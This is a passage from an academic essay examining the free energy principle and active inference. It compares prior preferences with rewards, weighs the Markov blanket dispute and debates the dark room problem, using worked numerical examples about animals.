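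The objection is correct, but it also applies to Friston's own definition of value. A walker who paces steadily spends a quarter of the time in each corner, so every corner has a probability of 0.25 and a value of −1.39 nats. Because these values are equal, they don't explain why the walker goes clockwise, or moves at all. Friston and Ao accept that circulating motion leaves value unchanged. The model's transition probabilities explain the pacing, and the value of a state explains it no better than reward does.

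Reward theorists can also avoid this problem by attaching rewards to something other than single states. Suppose the walker gets a reward of 1 for each clockwise step and nothing for standing still or turning back, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9. Pacing clockwise forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10. Pausing for one step first delays all of these rewards, so it is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9. The walker therefore does best by never stopping, contrary to Friston and Ao's claim that optimal control can only describe agents who would ideally end up doing nothing.

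Another way is to include more in the description of the state. An animal that values water when thirsty and food when hungry will go back and forth between the river and the meadow for as long as it lives. Friston and Ao do something similar in a simulation of an underpowered car that has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to park partway up the opposite one. Their model includes a variable, which they compare to satiety, that turns the penalty for being away from the parking place on or off. The circling walker shows that a value function over places is too simple to explain behaviour, but it doesn't show that reward is too simple to explain it.

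### Lifetimes and averages

The third step of the main argument assumes ergodicity, which means that the fraction of time one creature spends in a state equals the fraction of many similar creatures that are in that state at any one moment. Bruineberg and colleagues describe the assumptions behind this as "mild". That seems fair for sleeping rabbits, but not for creatures that settle into different ways of life. Suppose half a population lives on the coast and eats only fish, the other half lives inland and eats only meat, and nobody ever moves. The entropy of diet is 0.69 nats across the population but zero for each person, and the even split between fish and meat doesn't describe what anyone eats or wants to eat.

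Creatures also change as they age. A caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes have different habits, and a long enough period includes more time after an animal's death than before it. A theorist has to pick a period long enough for averages to stabilize but short enough to leave out growth and death. To do that, the theorist must already have decided which states count as the creature continuing to be itself.

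A further problem is that minimising surprisal at every moment does not guarantee the lowest long-term average, although Friston, Adams and Montague say it does. A choice made now can affect later surprisal. Suppose that a cold animal can stay put, with a surprisal of 1 nat an hour for ten hours, or swim an icy river, with 4 nats in the first hour and 0.2 in each of the other nine. Swimming gives the lower total, 5.8 nats against 10, but an animal that considered only the next hour would stay put. Friston and Ao allow that their method might find only a local minimum, and later versions of the theory take later outcomes into account by scoring whole policies by their expected free energy.

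To survive, a creature has to avoid the states that would kill it, but it doesn't have to minimize its entropy. A person whose temperature varies between 36.5 and 37.5 °C survives, even though their temperature has higher entropy than that of someone who stays at exactly 37 °C.

A creature's sensations also don't always reveal the state it is in. Friston and Ao assume that each bodily or environmental state produces its own sensation, so a creature that keeps its sensations within bounds also keeps its states within bounds. Carbon monoxide violates this assumption. It has no smell, so a sleeper in a room full of it may sense nothing unusual while being poisoned.

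### The dispute over the mathematics

The phrase "behaves as if" has been fairly loose so far. In later papers, Friston tries to prove a much stronger claim from physics, that any system with certain features behaves as if it held beliefs about its surroundings and were reducing the free energy of those beliefs. The main feature is a Markov blanket, a set of states that separates the inside of a system from the outside. For a cell, the blanket might be the membrane. Anyone who knew the state of the membrane would learn nothing more about the inside of the cell by examining the outside.

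Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found two definitions of a Markov blanket in this work. The first requires that the inside and the outside don't directly influence each other, and the second that they are statistically independent once the blanket's state is known. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy each definition but not the other, and a system that satisfies both but violates Friston's "free energy lemma", the theorem meant to justify talk of beliefs.

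Some newer versions of the principle add a condition that rules out circulating motion between different parts of the system. Biehl and colleagues proved that this condition and the ban on direct influence together prevent the "sensory" states from directly affecting the inside and the "active" states from directly affecting the outside. The names "sensory" and "active" then seem unjustified.

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021), in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, replied that of these observations "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They say the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket and in which no state is influenced by all the others, and admit that early papers didn't make this explicit. They also stipulate a steady state, in which the system's distribution over states doesn't change. They regard the added condition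 as a special case, though perhaps a common one in simple cell-like systems.

This reply protects the theorem by narrowing it, so it matters how many systems the theorem still covers. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) studied the simplest systems that could qualify, those with weak, linear interactions and random noise. They found that the conditions hold only when the agent affects its environment in the same way as the environment affects the agent. This is rarely true of living things. For example, the sun warms a lizard without being warmed by it.

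Aguilera and colleagues' second objection would matter even if the conditions were common. The principle describes the average motion of many copies of a system that share the same blanket state, and this average discards each copy's history. In one of their examples, a system spirals towards a resting point while the average motion points away from it. They compare the principle to the claim that organisms in a population maximise their fitness on average, which is little help in predicting what a particular organism will do next.

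Friston's allies conceded part of this. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, discuss an ambiguity that critics found in the equations, but argue that the critics misunderstood how surprisal and free energy reach their minima. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, grants that the derivations he discusses are largely correct and that the usual version of the principle doesn't suit certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on paths, which assigns probabilities to whole histories of a system, would do better. It could describe the person pacing round the room, but surprisal would then be a property of a route rather than a corner, and the equation V(s) = ln P(s | m) would no longer define value.

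*On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022) presents the principle as a modelling method. Its co-authors include Friston and one of the critics, Beren Millidge. The method starts from a stipulated definition of a "thing" and lets researchers write equations for whatever fits the definition. Ramstead and colleagues say that such systems "look as if" they were estimating the causes of their sensations. This claim is modest and defensible, but a method for describing things can't show that creatures value the states they occupy.

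The scope of the principle is still unsettled. *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) still assumes a steady state. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, a 2025 paper in Friston's tradition, notes that nobody has established a comparable description for some important classes of open system, including certain mixtures of chemicals that react as they spread.

*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) reports simulations of such a mixture, whose spots grow and divide rather like cells. The free energy calculated for each spot rose and fell over its life cycle. But it closely followed a much simpler description of the spot, partly because both depended on the spot's size, and the paper attributes the pattern to "well-behaved chemical dynamics, not Bayesian inference". The evidence that the spots are ergodic is incomplete, and the formula used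 for free energy is approximate. Even so, the spots, like the marble, show that a researcher can calculate a free energy for something without learning that it has beliefs or values.

As Biehl and colleagues say, none of this refutes a theorist who assumes from the start that animals minimise free energy. Such a theorist can offer the assumption as a hypothesis about brains and test it by experiment, but can't claim that it follows from the fact that animals exist.

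### From often occupied to valued

Even if the first four steps succeed, the fifth still has to get from the states a creature often occupies to the states it values. Bruineberg and colleagues openly move from the descriptive claim that well-adapted creatures are usually in their characteristic states to the normative claim that being in those states is enough for being well adapted. This move is plausible for body temperature but much harder to defend for chronic illness.

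Suppose a woman's back has hurt on four days out of five for twenty years. If probability means how often she is in a state, pain has a value of ln 0.8, or −0.22 nats, and freedom from pain has a value of ln 0.2, or −1.61 nats. Pain is then the more valuable state by 1.39 nats. Yet she takes painkillers, does her exercises and would pay a lot for a cure. Back pain seldom kills anyone, so the threat that illness poses to survival doesn't explain why she wants to be rid of it.

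Friston and Ao have a better reply. Their probabilities are conditional on m, the kind of creature in question, and they warn that a system can keep to a few states and still have high average surprisal if those states aren't characteristic of its kind. If the model for human beings gives a probability of 0.05 to a painful back and 0.95 to a comfortable one, pain has a surprisal of 3.00 nats and comfort 0.05 nats. The woman's average surprisal is 0.8 × 3.00 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 2.41 nats, so she has good reason to want a change.

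That verdict is right, but the reply undermines the earlier steps. The third step requires entropy to equal average surprisal, but the woman's average surprisal is high while the entropy of her own days is only 0.50 nats. She has also survived for twenty years with high surprisal, so survival doesn't show that a creature keeps its surprisal low. In the first four steps, P has to be how often a creature is actually in each state. In the fifth, it has to be a prior preference, which the creature can fail to meet for decades. The argument looks valid only because it uses the same symbol for both.

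Value and low surprisal can still differ if P is the frequency of a state across the whole species, because some ailments are typical of human beings. Most people over fifty have trouble focusing on small print, yet they buy reading glasses to correct it. People also value some things that they rarely do, and critics of the theory often cite reproduction as an example.

An expectation theorist can still say that natural selection gave people a prior preference for painless backs and sharp eyesight, whatever their backs and eyes are like. That may well be true, but the theorist is then assuming what Friston set out to derive from survival.

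## Turning rewards into expectations and back

A theorist who assumes that animals have prior preferences still has to explain how these differ from rewards. Numerically, the two are nearly the same, since one line of algebra turns any reward function into a prior preference and taking logarithms turns it back. The differences come from how an animal uses the numbers, because maximizing reward is not the same as making outcomes match a target.

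### From a reward to a probability

To make the conversion, raise e to the power of each outcome's reward, then divide by the sum of the results so that the probabilities add up to 1:

P(o) = exp(r(o)) / Z

Here o is an outcome, r(o) is its reward and Z is the sum of the exponentiated rewards. Suppose a squirrel's reward is 2.20 for finding food and 0 for finding none. The exponentials are about 9 and 1, so the prior preference gives food a probability of 0.9 and no food 0.1. In the other direction, ln P(o) = r(o) − ln Z, which is −0.105 for food and −2.303 for no food. These are the original rewards minus 2.303, so the gap between them is still 2.20.

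*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) converts rewards into expectations with P(o) ∝ exp(β r(o)), where β measures how strongly the creature is motivated. Subtracting the same amount from every reward leaves these expectations unchanged, but multiplying every reward by the same amount can change them. If the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of food when β is 1, raising β to 3 makes them 9³, or 729 to 1, and the prior preference for food rises from 0.9 to 729/730, or about 0.9986. The value of β matters for a creature that tries to match this distribution, but not for one that simply maximises average reward, because tripling every reward leaves the best option the best.

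Sajid and colleagues accept that a reward function can be read as a log prior preference and vice versa, but they point out that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a distribution spends time in each state in proportion to its probability. Matching makes sense for choosing between dinners, since someone who slightly prefers curry to pasta doesn't want curry every night. It makes much less sense for being fed at all, because a prior preference of 0.9 for food, taken literally, is a target of going hungry one time in ten.

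### Two formulas for expected free energy

Active inference favours policies with a low expected free energy, G. One formula for it is risk plus ambiguity:

G = D[Q(o) ‖ P(o)] + the average of H[P(o | x)]

Q(o) is the creature's forecast of what it will observe if it follows the policy, and P(o) is its prior preference. Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, so it is zero when the forecast equals the preference. Ambiguity is the entropy outcomes would still have if the creature knew the hidden state x, averaged over the states it forecasts.

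The other formula is expected surprisal minus information gain:

G = the average of −ln P(o) − the average of D[Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x)]

The first term is the average surprisal of the forecast outcomes under the prior preference. This term determined the hungry rat's choice between its nest and a search. The second, information gain, is how far the creature expects an outcome to change its beliefs about the hidden state. *Planning and navigation as active inference* (Kaplan and Friston, 2018) adds another term for learning how the world works, such as which outcomes a given state tends to produce. Friston's defenders use information gain to explain why animals don't just hide in a dark room.

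The two formulas are equal because expected surprisal is the risk plus the entropy of the forecast outcomes. Part of that entropy comes from uncertainty about the hidden state. This part equals the information gain, which is how much the outcome is expected to reduce that uncertainty. The rest is ambiguity. Subtracting the information gain from expected surprisal therefore leaves risk plus ambiguity.

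Suppose the squirrel can visit a feeder, which always has food, or a tree, where it finds food nine times in ten. The squirrel's prior preference for food is 0.9. The expected log preference is −0.105 for the feeder and 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.325 for the tree, so a reward maximiser goes to the feeder. But the forecast for the tree matches the prior preference exactly, so its divergence from that preference is zero, while the feeder's is ln(1/0.9) = 0.105. A squirrel that only wanted to match its prior preference would go to the tree.

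Expected free energy can support either choice, depending on why the tree is unreliable. The squirrel may not know whether the tree has a crop this year, and would find out in one visit. Or it may know the tree well, and finding a nut there depends on luck.

| | Feeder | Tree with an unknown crop | Tree where nuts are a matter of luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected surprisal | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
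| Information gain | 0 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Risk | 0.105 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguity | 0 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Expected free energy | 0.105 | 0 | 0.325 |

The squirrel goes to the tree if the crop is unknown, but to the feeder if finding nuts is a matter of luck, because the tree then has an ambiguity of 0.325 nats. Its chance of finding food at the tree is 0.9 in both cases. When the crop is unknown, the squirrel gives up a tenth of a meal, on average, to find out whether the tree is bearing, and it would do this even if it were never going to pass the tree again.

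A stronger preference for food also makes the squirrel choose the feeder. With β at 3, the feeder's score falls to about 0.001 nats, below the 0.335 of the tree with the unknown crop. In general, the tree's score exceeds the feeder's by 0.220β − 0.325, where 0.220 is the average reward the squirrel loses by choosing the tree and 0.325 is the information it gains there. Since β multiplies only the reward, the squirrel chooses the feeder once β passes about 1.48, which corresponds to a prior preference of about 0.963 for food.

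This weakens a common argument for active inference, that it puts reward and information on one scale without anyone having to choose how to weigh them. Sajid and colleagues say that most reinforcement learning methods need a parameter for this weighting and that active inference has none, although they add that the precision of various priors plays a similar role. In the squirrel's case, the prior preference sets the weighting. Changing that preference from 0.9 to 0.97 shifts the weighting enough to reverse the squirrel's choice.

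### When the two frameworks agree

Da Costa and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, any sequence of actions that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward. They assume that the creature knows how its actions change the world, infers hidden states exactly, and has a prior preference derived from a reward function by the formula above. They also let β grow without limit, so that the preference puts all its probability on the most rewarding outcomes. If several sequences tie and the creature can see what state it is in, it picks the one that leaves its future states most varied.

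Longer plans cause trouble for the standard version of active inference because it defines a policy as a fixed list of actions. Suppose that the squirrel can wait under a bush, where food turns up 60 per cent of the time, or walk to a fork in the path. Food is equally likely to be to the left or the right of the fork, and the squirrel will see where it is on arrival. "Walk to the fork, then go left" and "walk to the fork, then go right" each succeed half the time, so waiting under the bush is better than either. But the squirrel would do better still to walk to the fork, look, and go wherever the food is, which works every time.

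Da Costa and colleagues prove that the standard version is guaranteed to find the reward-maximising action only when planning one step ahead. A newer version, introduced in *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020), finds it over any finite number of steps. In this version, a creature considers what it would believe after each possible outcome and what it would then do. When the creature's preferences are very strong, this method becomes the same as backward induction, a classic planning method that solves the last decision first and works back to the present. In practice, the newer version usually relies on approximate inference, so its performance depends on how good the approximation is.

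These theorems show that active inference can imitate a reward maximiser if someone supplies the reward function. The imitation is perfect only when the preference is so extreme that matching the preferred distribution and maximising reward are the same. The theorems don't show that reward maximisers are really matching a distribution.

Friston and colleagues give an example meant to defeat reward maximisers. A gambler faces three levers. Of the left and right levers, one wins money and the other loses it, but the gambler doesn't know which. The middle lever pays nothing but reveals which side wins. After pulling a side lever, the gambler may not switch to the other side. Friston and colleagues say that every sequence of pulls has the same expected payoff, so only the desire to resolve uncertainty favours the middle lever.

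That is true of sequences fixed in advance, but a reward maximiser needn't fix them. Suppose the stakes are £1 a pull and there are three pulls. Choosing a side at random earns nothing on average. Pulling the middle lever and then the winning side twice earns £2. So even a gambler who cares only about money has a good reason to seek the information.

Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, points out that the best possible reward maximiser already seeks information whenever the later rewards outweigh what it gives up to get the information. Standard active inference plans as though it will learn nothing, then adds a bonus for information. Wei proves that the bonus partly makes up for this shortsighted planning, in that it lowers the ceiling on how much reward the planner can lose compared with the best reward maximiser. A lower ceiling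 doesn't guarantee a smaller loss, and the proof assumes that every step brings at least 2 nats of information and that the planner's preferences are strong enough to keep it on task.

The newer version plans for what it will learn and also keeps the bonus, so it values information both for the rewards it leads to and for its own sake. Wei warns that such an agent may be distracted from its goals unless its preferences are strong. The squirrel inspecting a tree it will never visit again is a small example of this distraction.

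A defender of active inference could reply that real creatures are like this. Da Costa and colleagues cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open instead of always taking the most rewarding choice. But they also say that exploring usually brings in more reward over time, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter. A better test would offer people information they can't use and measure how much reward they give up for it. Even then, a reward theorist could add a reward for learning, as many designers of artificial agents already do.

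### Soft goals, hard goals and stepping stones

In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested how much the choice of prior preference matters. Their simulated agents started in the top left square of a three-by-three grid and had to reach the bottom right. The agents could see where they were but had to learn what their actions did. At the start of each attempt, they compared 256 sequences of four moves, six of which led to the goal.

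Some agents had hard preferences, which put nearly all the probability on one square. Others had soft preferences, which spread the probability over many squares, with more on those nearer the goal. The researchers also gave half the agents a different preference for each time step, so that the squares along one route served as intermediate goals, a method they call goal shaping. Each of the four combinations had ten agents, and each agent made 200 attempts.

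All ten agents with hard preferences and intermediate goals reached the final square on every attempt from the eighth onwards. Those with soft preferences and intermediate goals took longer to learn and still failed occasionally. Agents without intermediate goals did worse. Their success rate fell sharply at around the fiftieth attempt, then recovered to at least 60 per cent on most attempts. Among these agents, those with soft preferences did slightly better than those with hard ones, but this result comes from a single tiny maze.

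The agents that followed a set route also learned less about the grid. Those without intermediate goals eventually discovered all six successful routes. Torresan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these agents might cope better if one route were blocked.

Designers of reward-seeking agents face the same choices. They can reward only the final goal or also progress towards it, and they can make the rewards large or small. Active inference replaces the reward function with a probability distribution, but designers still have to choose that distribution. In this experiment, the agents whose designers had told them the route got the best results.

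### Where expected free energy comes from

Active inference would have an advantage over reward theories if expected free energy followed from the free energy principle. Supporters of active inference usually argue that it does, because creatures minimise free energy and so should plan by choosing the policies that will minimise it in the future. Since creatures don't yet know what they will observe, they have to minimise the free energy they expect.

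Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, show that this argument leads to a quantity other than expected free energy. They apply the ordinary formula for free energy to a future moment and average over the outcomes the creature forecasts. The result, which they call the free energy of the future, equals expected free energy plus information gain. Expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus information gain, and they conclude that curiosity is in its formula "by construction".

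The subtraction also usually makes expected free energy lower than expected surprisal, whereas ordinary free energy is an upper bound on surprisal. The tree with the unknown crop has an expected free energy of zero, the lowest possible score in that example, but its expected surprisal is 0.325 nats, three times the feeder's.

A creature minimising the free energy of the future may be indifferent to information, though Millidge and colleagues make the stronger claim that it would avoid exploring. By their equation, the free energy of the future here equals the expected surprisal, which is 0.105 nats for the feeder and 0.325 for either version of the tree. The squirrel would go to the feeder every time, as a reward maximiser would, and would neither seek nor avoid information.

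They propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the divergence between the future a creature predicts and the one it desires. Unlike expected free energy, it becomes ordinary free energy once the creature knows what it has observed. But it leaves out ambiguity, so both versions of the tree score zero and the squirrel goes there every time. The three candidates therefore lead to three different choices for the squirrel, and the free energy principle alone doesn't determine which candidate to use.

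Researchers have since tried to bring planning back under ordinary free energy by changing the creature's model instead of the formula. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025) adds priors that represent the creature's preferences and "epistemic priors" that favour informative courses of action. With suitable epistemic priors, the ordinary free energy of the enlarged model equals the expected free energy averaged over policies, plus a term for complexity. Nuijten (2026), in a paper with the same title, reports that in experiments these priors produced information-seeking behaviour and the method worked in environments too large for existing methods that store their models as tables. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the approach to agents that are still learning how their world works.

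This result is useful for building such agents, because one procedure can now handle perception, learning and planning. But it doesn't answer Millidge and colleagues' objection. The epistemic priors are chosen to produce expected free energy, so the curiosity is still built in. They are also unusual, because one of them gives more probability to states whose outcomes are unambiguous according to the agent's current beliefs, whereas an ordinary prior is settled before inference starts.

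In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues look for a single definition of expected free energy from which all four of the usual formulas follow. They keep the forecast and the target strictly separate, which earlier papers often failed to do. They can derive all four formulas by defining expected free energy as risk over outcomes plus ambiguity, as in the squirrel example, but nobody has rigorously justified that definition. There is a justification for using risk over hidden states instead, but then only two of the formulas follow.

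The definition that yields every formula also limits what a creature can prefer. To derive the formulas, Champion and colleagues have to assume that each state produces outcomes with the same probabilities in the target as in the world. Suppose an animal's model contains only a good patch, which yields food with probability 0.8, and a bad patch, which yields it with probability 0.1. Whatever mixture of patches the animal aims for, the target probability of food has to lie between 0.1 and 0.8. The animal can't have a prior preference of 0.9, however hungry it is. This restriction is serious because a prior preference was supposed to be a standard that the world might fail to meet.

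### What choices can reveal

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem about decisions under uncertainty. A way of deciding is admissible if no alternative does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald showed that, for a given set of losses (how bad each outcome is) and under fairly general conditions, every admissible way of deciding is optimal given some set of prior beliefs. A theorist can therefore take any sensible pattern of choices, pick the losses, and find beliefs that make the choices optimal.

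The theorist could also have weighed the two mistakes differently and inferred different beliefs. Suppose a calm rabbit thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a rustle is a fox, and that ignoring a fox is 90 times as bad as running from nothing. It weighs 0.1 × 90 against 0.9 × 1, a ratio of 10 to 1 in favour of running. A gloomy rabbit thinks the two mistakes are equally bad but puts the chance of a fox at 10/11, so its ratio is also 10 to 1. If a fox is three times as likely as the wind to make a particular rustle, both ratios become 30 to 1. The rabbits will run from the same rustles, even though the calm one runs because it fears being eaten and the gloomy one because it overestimates the number of foxes.

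Suppose both rabbits learn from long experience that one rustle in ten is a fox. The calm rabbit already believed this, so it keeps running. The gloomy rabbit now weighs 0.1 against 0.9 and stays put. Behaviour across several situations can therefore distinguish a forecast from a cost, because evidence changes forecasts but not costs.

The same method won't separate a reward from a prior preference, since evidence about what will happen changes neither. Taking the logarithm of a prior preference gives exactly a reward, and exponentiating the reward gives back the prior preference. The expectation theorist can therefore say that a reward is only a prior preference in another form, and the reward theorist can say the reverse. Neither claim supports one theory over the other, because the conversion works equally well in both directions.

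Some versions of active inference make a distinctive prediction because they let agents learn their preferences from the outcomes they usually get. Sajid and colleagues simulated such agents crossing a frozen lake, a standard test problem for reinforcement learning. They point out that these agents can even settle into behaviour that minimises reward. Evidence that animals come to seek out whatever they are used to, however bad it is for them, would support this version of the expectation account. But a reward theorist could also explain that evidence by allowing rewards to grow with familiarity.

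Behaviour can still be evidence against a particular theory. If an experimenter already knows that a squirrel's prior preference is 0.9, expected free energy predicts that the squirrel will visit the tree with the unknown crop, while a theory that counts only food as reward predicts that it will visit the feeder. Whichever prediction is correct, the squirrel's choices won't show whether the 2.20 attached to food measures the pleasure of eating, a probability in the squirrel's nervous system, or a desire.

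## The dark room and other tests of surprise minimisation

If creatures act to minimise surprisal, they should find the most predictable place they can and stay there. In a dark, silent, empty room nothing happens, so a creature can be almost certain of what it will sense next. Critics of the free energy principle call this the dark room problem. Their argument has three premises:

1. Creatures act only to minimise surprisal.
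2. A dark, empty room has lower surprisal than almost anywhere else.
3. People and most other animals don't seek out such rooms and stay in them.

If the second and third premises are true, the first must be false.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, point out that hunger in a dark room is highly predictable, which weakens the obvious reply that anyone in the room would get hungry and leave to find food. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein, who says that he could lie there with his eyes shut and predict perfectly well that he would get hungrier and hungrier and then die. The hungry rat in the first section was in the same position, because it forecast less surprise in the nest than outside. Real rats go out anyway, and the critics ask why minimising surprisal should make them leave.

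Sun and Firestone direct the objection at predictive processing, a family of theories on which the brain's main task is to minimise prediction error, the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses. These theories are close to Friston's because, under simplifying assumptions, minimising surprisal amounts to minimising a weighted sum of prediction errors, as Baltieri and Buckley (2019) explain in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference*. They define the dark room as the state an agent would occupy if it only minimised prediction errors.

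### Three problems in one

*The Problems with Prediction* (Sims, 2017) argues that the dark room problem combines three separate worries. The first is which states a creature expects, and why these aren't simply the states with the least stimulation. The second is why creatures play, explore and take advantage of windfalls. For example, a wolf used to eating a little deer eats more than its usual portion when deer suddenly become plentiful. The third is whether the theory has empirical content. A theorist can answer the first two worries by giving the creature suitable priors, but a theory that allows any priors at all may not rule anything out.

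The easiest way to avoid all three is to give up the first premise. Surprisal minimisation could share control of behaviour with a separate system that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, without modelling why. A hungry animal would then leave the room because leaving has led to food before. Sims thinks few supporters of predictive processing will accept this, because they value the theory for explaining perception and action with a single mechanism. Most therefore reject the second premise.

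### Surprisal depends on the model

In *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), a dialogue with the information theorist Christopher Thornton and the philosopher Andy Clark, Friston answers that a dark room minimises the entropy of what a creature senses, H(s), but the theory is about the average surprisal of what it senses under its model, H(s | m).

Suppose a person's model assigns a probability of 0.95 to light and 0.05 to darkness, while a cave beetle's model does the reverse. Outdoors, it is light 90% of the time.

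| | Entropy of what is sensed | Average surprisal for the person | Average surprisal for the beetle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 3.00 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Outdoors | 0.33 nats | 0.35 nats | 2.70 nats |

Surprise minimisation implies that a person should leave the dark room but a cave beetle should stay, because they have different prior expectations. Friston points out that some animals are adapted to caves, and Bruineberg and colleagues add that a bat might well expect to spend long periods in the dark. Hunger likewise has high surprisal under a prior preference for being fed, even when it is predictable.

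This reply defeats the second premise, but the whole explanation then rests on the person's priors. In the 2012 dialogue, Thornton presents this as a dilemma. If creatures have no substantive model, the theory makes the definite prediction that they will behave very stupidly. If they can have any model, the theory seems true by definition. Friston accepts part of this. He says that dark-room creatures can exist only if they can exist, and that the tautology is deliberate, like saying that fit organisms are those that survive. Clark is more worried, because he thinks the principle is compatible with so many ways of life that most of the explanation of human minds may have to come from elsewhere.

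Sun and Firestone compare Friston's reply to an old dispute about behaviourism. B. F. Skinner wanted to explain all human behaviour by reinforcement, but people talk to themselves and children imitate the sounds of cars without anyone rewarding them. Skinner said such people reinforce themselves. Noam Chomsky objected that this was either false or so loose that it could explain anything. Sun and Firestone think the same objection applies to predictions about oneself. A theorist can say that people dance because they predict they won't keep still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

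The comparison is fair for dancing and charity but less fair for blood sugar and body temperature. Physiologists can measure the range in which a healthy body keeps these, and a theorist can use that range as a prior before looking at what anyone does. The theory then makes a testable prediction. In *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room", which has a drip with the right balance of electrolytes, a thermostat and whatever else the body needs. Someone whose priors concerned only bodily states should be content to stay there for life, but it seems unlikely that anyone would be. Prisoners in solitary confinement have much of what the body needs and generally want to get out. So the version with independently measured priors looks false, and the version that adds a prior for every other human interest is open to Chomsky's objection.

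### Leaving out of curiosity

*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) replies to Sun and Firestone that someone in the Homeostatic Room might leave to find out what is outside. Leaving raises prediction error at first, but what a creature learns outside helps it predict better later. A creature that minimises prediction error over a long period should therefore be curious now.

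A simple version of this argument depends heavily on the period over which surprisal is added up. Suppose that leaving the room adds 3 nats of surprisal on the first day and reduces it by 0.1 nats on every day after that. The reductions offset the initial increase after 30 more days, so a creature that plans for the next fortnight should stay, and one that plans for the next year should leave. Sun and Firestone complain that Seth and colleagues never say which period applies to people, referring only to "long temporal horizons". They also mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes an exciting trip. With two weeks to live, this patient has too little time to offset the added surprisal, yet many people in that position would go.

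Active inference can also explain the trip by information gain, which expected free energy counts as a benefit in itself. Friston says that people entering a dark room first turn on the light. Lundh (2026), in a review of the book *Active Inference*, takes this to show that the dark room objection is misdirected. If a chair is equally likely to be in any of four corners, turning on the light provides ln 4, or 1.39 nats, of information about its location. The dying traveller may gain even more information from seeing the Himalayas for the first time.

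Seth and colleagues say that this preference for information follows from the mathematics and isn't added ad hoc. But three of the four, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley, had argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* that curiosity was built into the formula, and their earlier argument is more convincing.

Curiosity also runs out, since the light reveals where the chair is only once, but people replay favourite songs and reread poems they know by heart. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on learning. They score a policy by its expected utility plus the entropy of its outcomes, where utility is the log of the prior preference. Someone who likes four chocolate bars equally gets an entropy of zero by always buying the same one and 1.39 nats by choosing at random. Someone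 buying a car usually has a strong favourite, so expected utility matters more. This account explains a taste for variety but makes rereading the same poem harder to explain.

Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters "in the details", but they call such activities rare and point to successful models of eye movements. Sun and Firestone reply that nobody was disputing eye movements, and that art, adventure and helping strangers are central to human life. They are right about what is in dispute, since a theory can explain very well where people look next without explaining why they have children.

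### Confident predictions

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* (2020) that people leave dark rooms because they are optimists. The brain predicts good outcomes, such as adequate blood sugar even in a famine, confidently enough to act on those predictions. When the outcomes don't occur, prediction error builds up until the person acts to reduce it.

Placebo treatment provides some independent evidence that experimenters can manipulate precision, the confidence placed in a prediction, and that it isn't only a number theorists choose afterwards. Patients who confidently expect a treatment to relieve pain feel less pain, and the effect reaches as far as the spinal cord. Experimenters can change the size of the effect by changing how confident people are. If the relief falls too far short of what people expected, they soon lose confidence in later predictions. But placebo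 relief happens inside the body, and it doesn't show that a similar prediction makes a hungry person walk to a shop.

The optimism reply also has to account for people who refuse food. Sun and Firestone argued that evidence must be able to change the prediction of a meal or a drink, because people on a religious fast or a hunger strike stop expecting to eat or drink. Adding an exception for each case would turn the prediction into a description of whatever people do. Van de Cruys and colleagues answer that precision varies, and that a hunger striker's political expectations temporarily have higher precision than the expectations about food. That could be true, but if the striker gives up and eats, a theorist can say that the expectations about food regained the higher precision. Without a separate measure of precision, neither outcome would count against the theory.

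Sun and Firestone's main reply is that optimism presupposes desire. An optimist predicts that what they want will happen. For most people this might be a feast with friends, but for an ascetic it might be a day of solitary meditation. A theorist can't tell which predictions are optimistic without knowing what each person wants, and the theory was supposed to avoid appealing to desire.

They also describe cases in which people try to make their own predictions false. Someone going out for the evening predicts that they will drink too much, so they take less cash and ask their friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions drive action, this prediction should make them drink too much. Similarly, an investor who predicts a crash doesn't try to cause one. Distinguishing forecasts from prior preferences handles these cases easily. The person going out forecasts getting drunk but has a prior preference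 for staying fairly sober, and only the prior preference guides action. But Van de Cruys and colleagues say that there is "no essential difference" between goals and predictions, so they can't use this solution unless they withdraw that claim.

Some criticism comes from Friston's own side. In *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind*, Fisher and Hohwy (2024) think the original objection is easy to dismiss, because a creature's model may or may not include dark rooms among its usual states. But they reject the optimism reply, because a creature that goes into a dark room expecting to be in its usual state is just as "optimistic", in this sense, as one that goes out.

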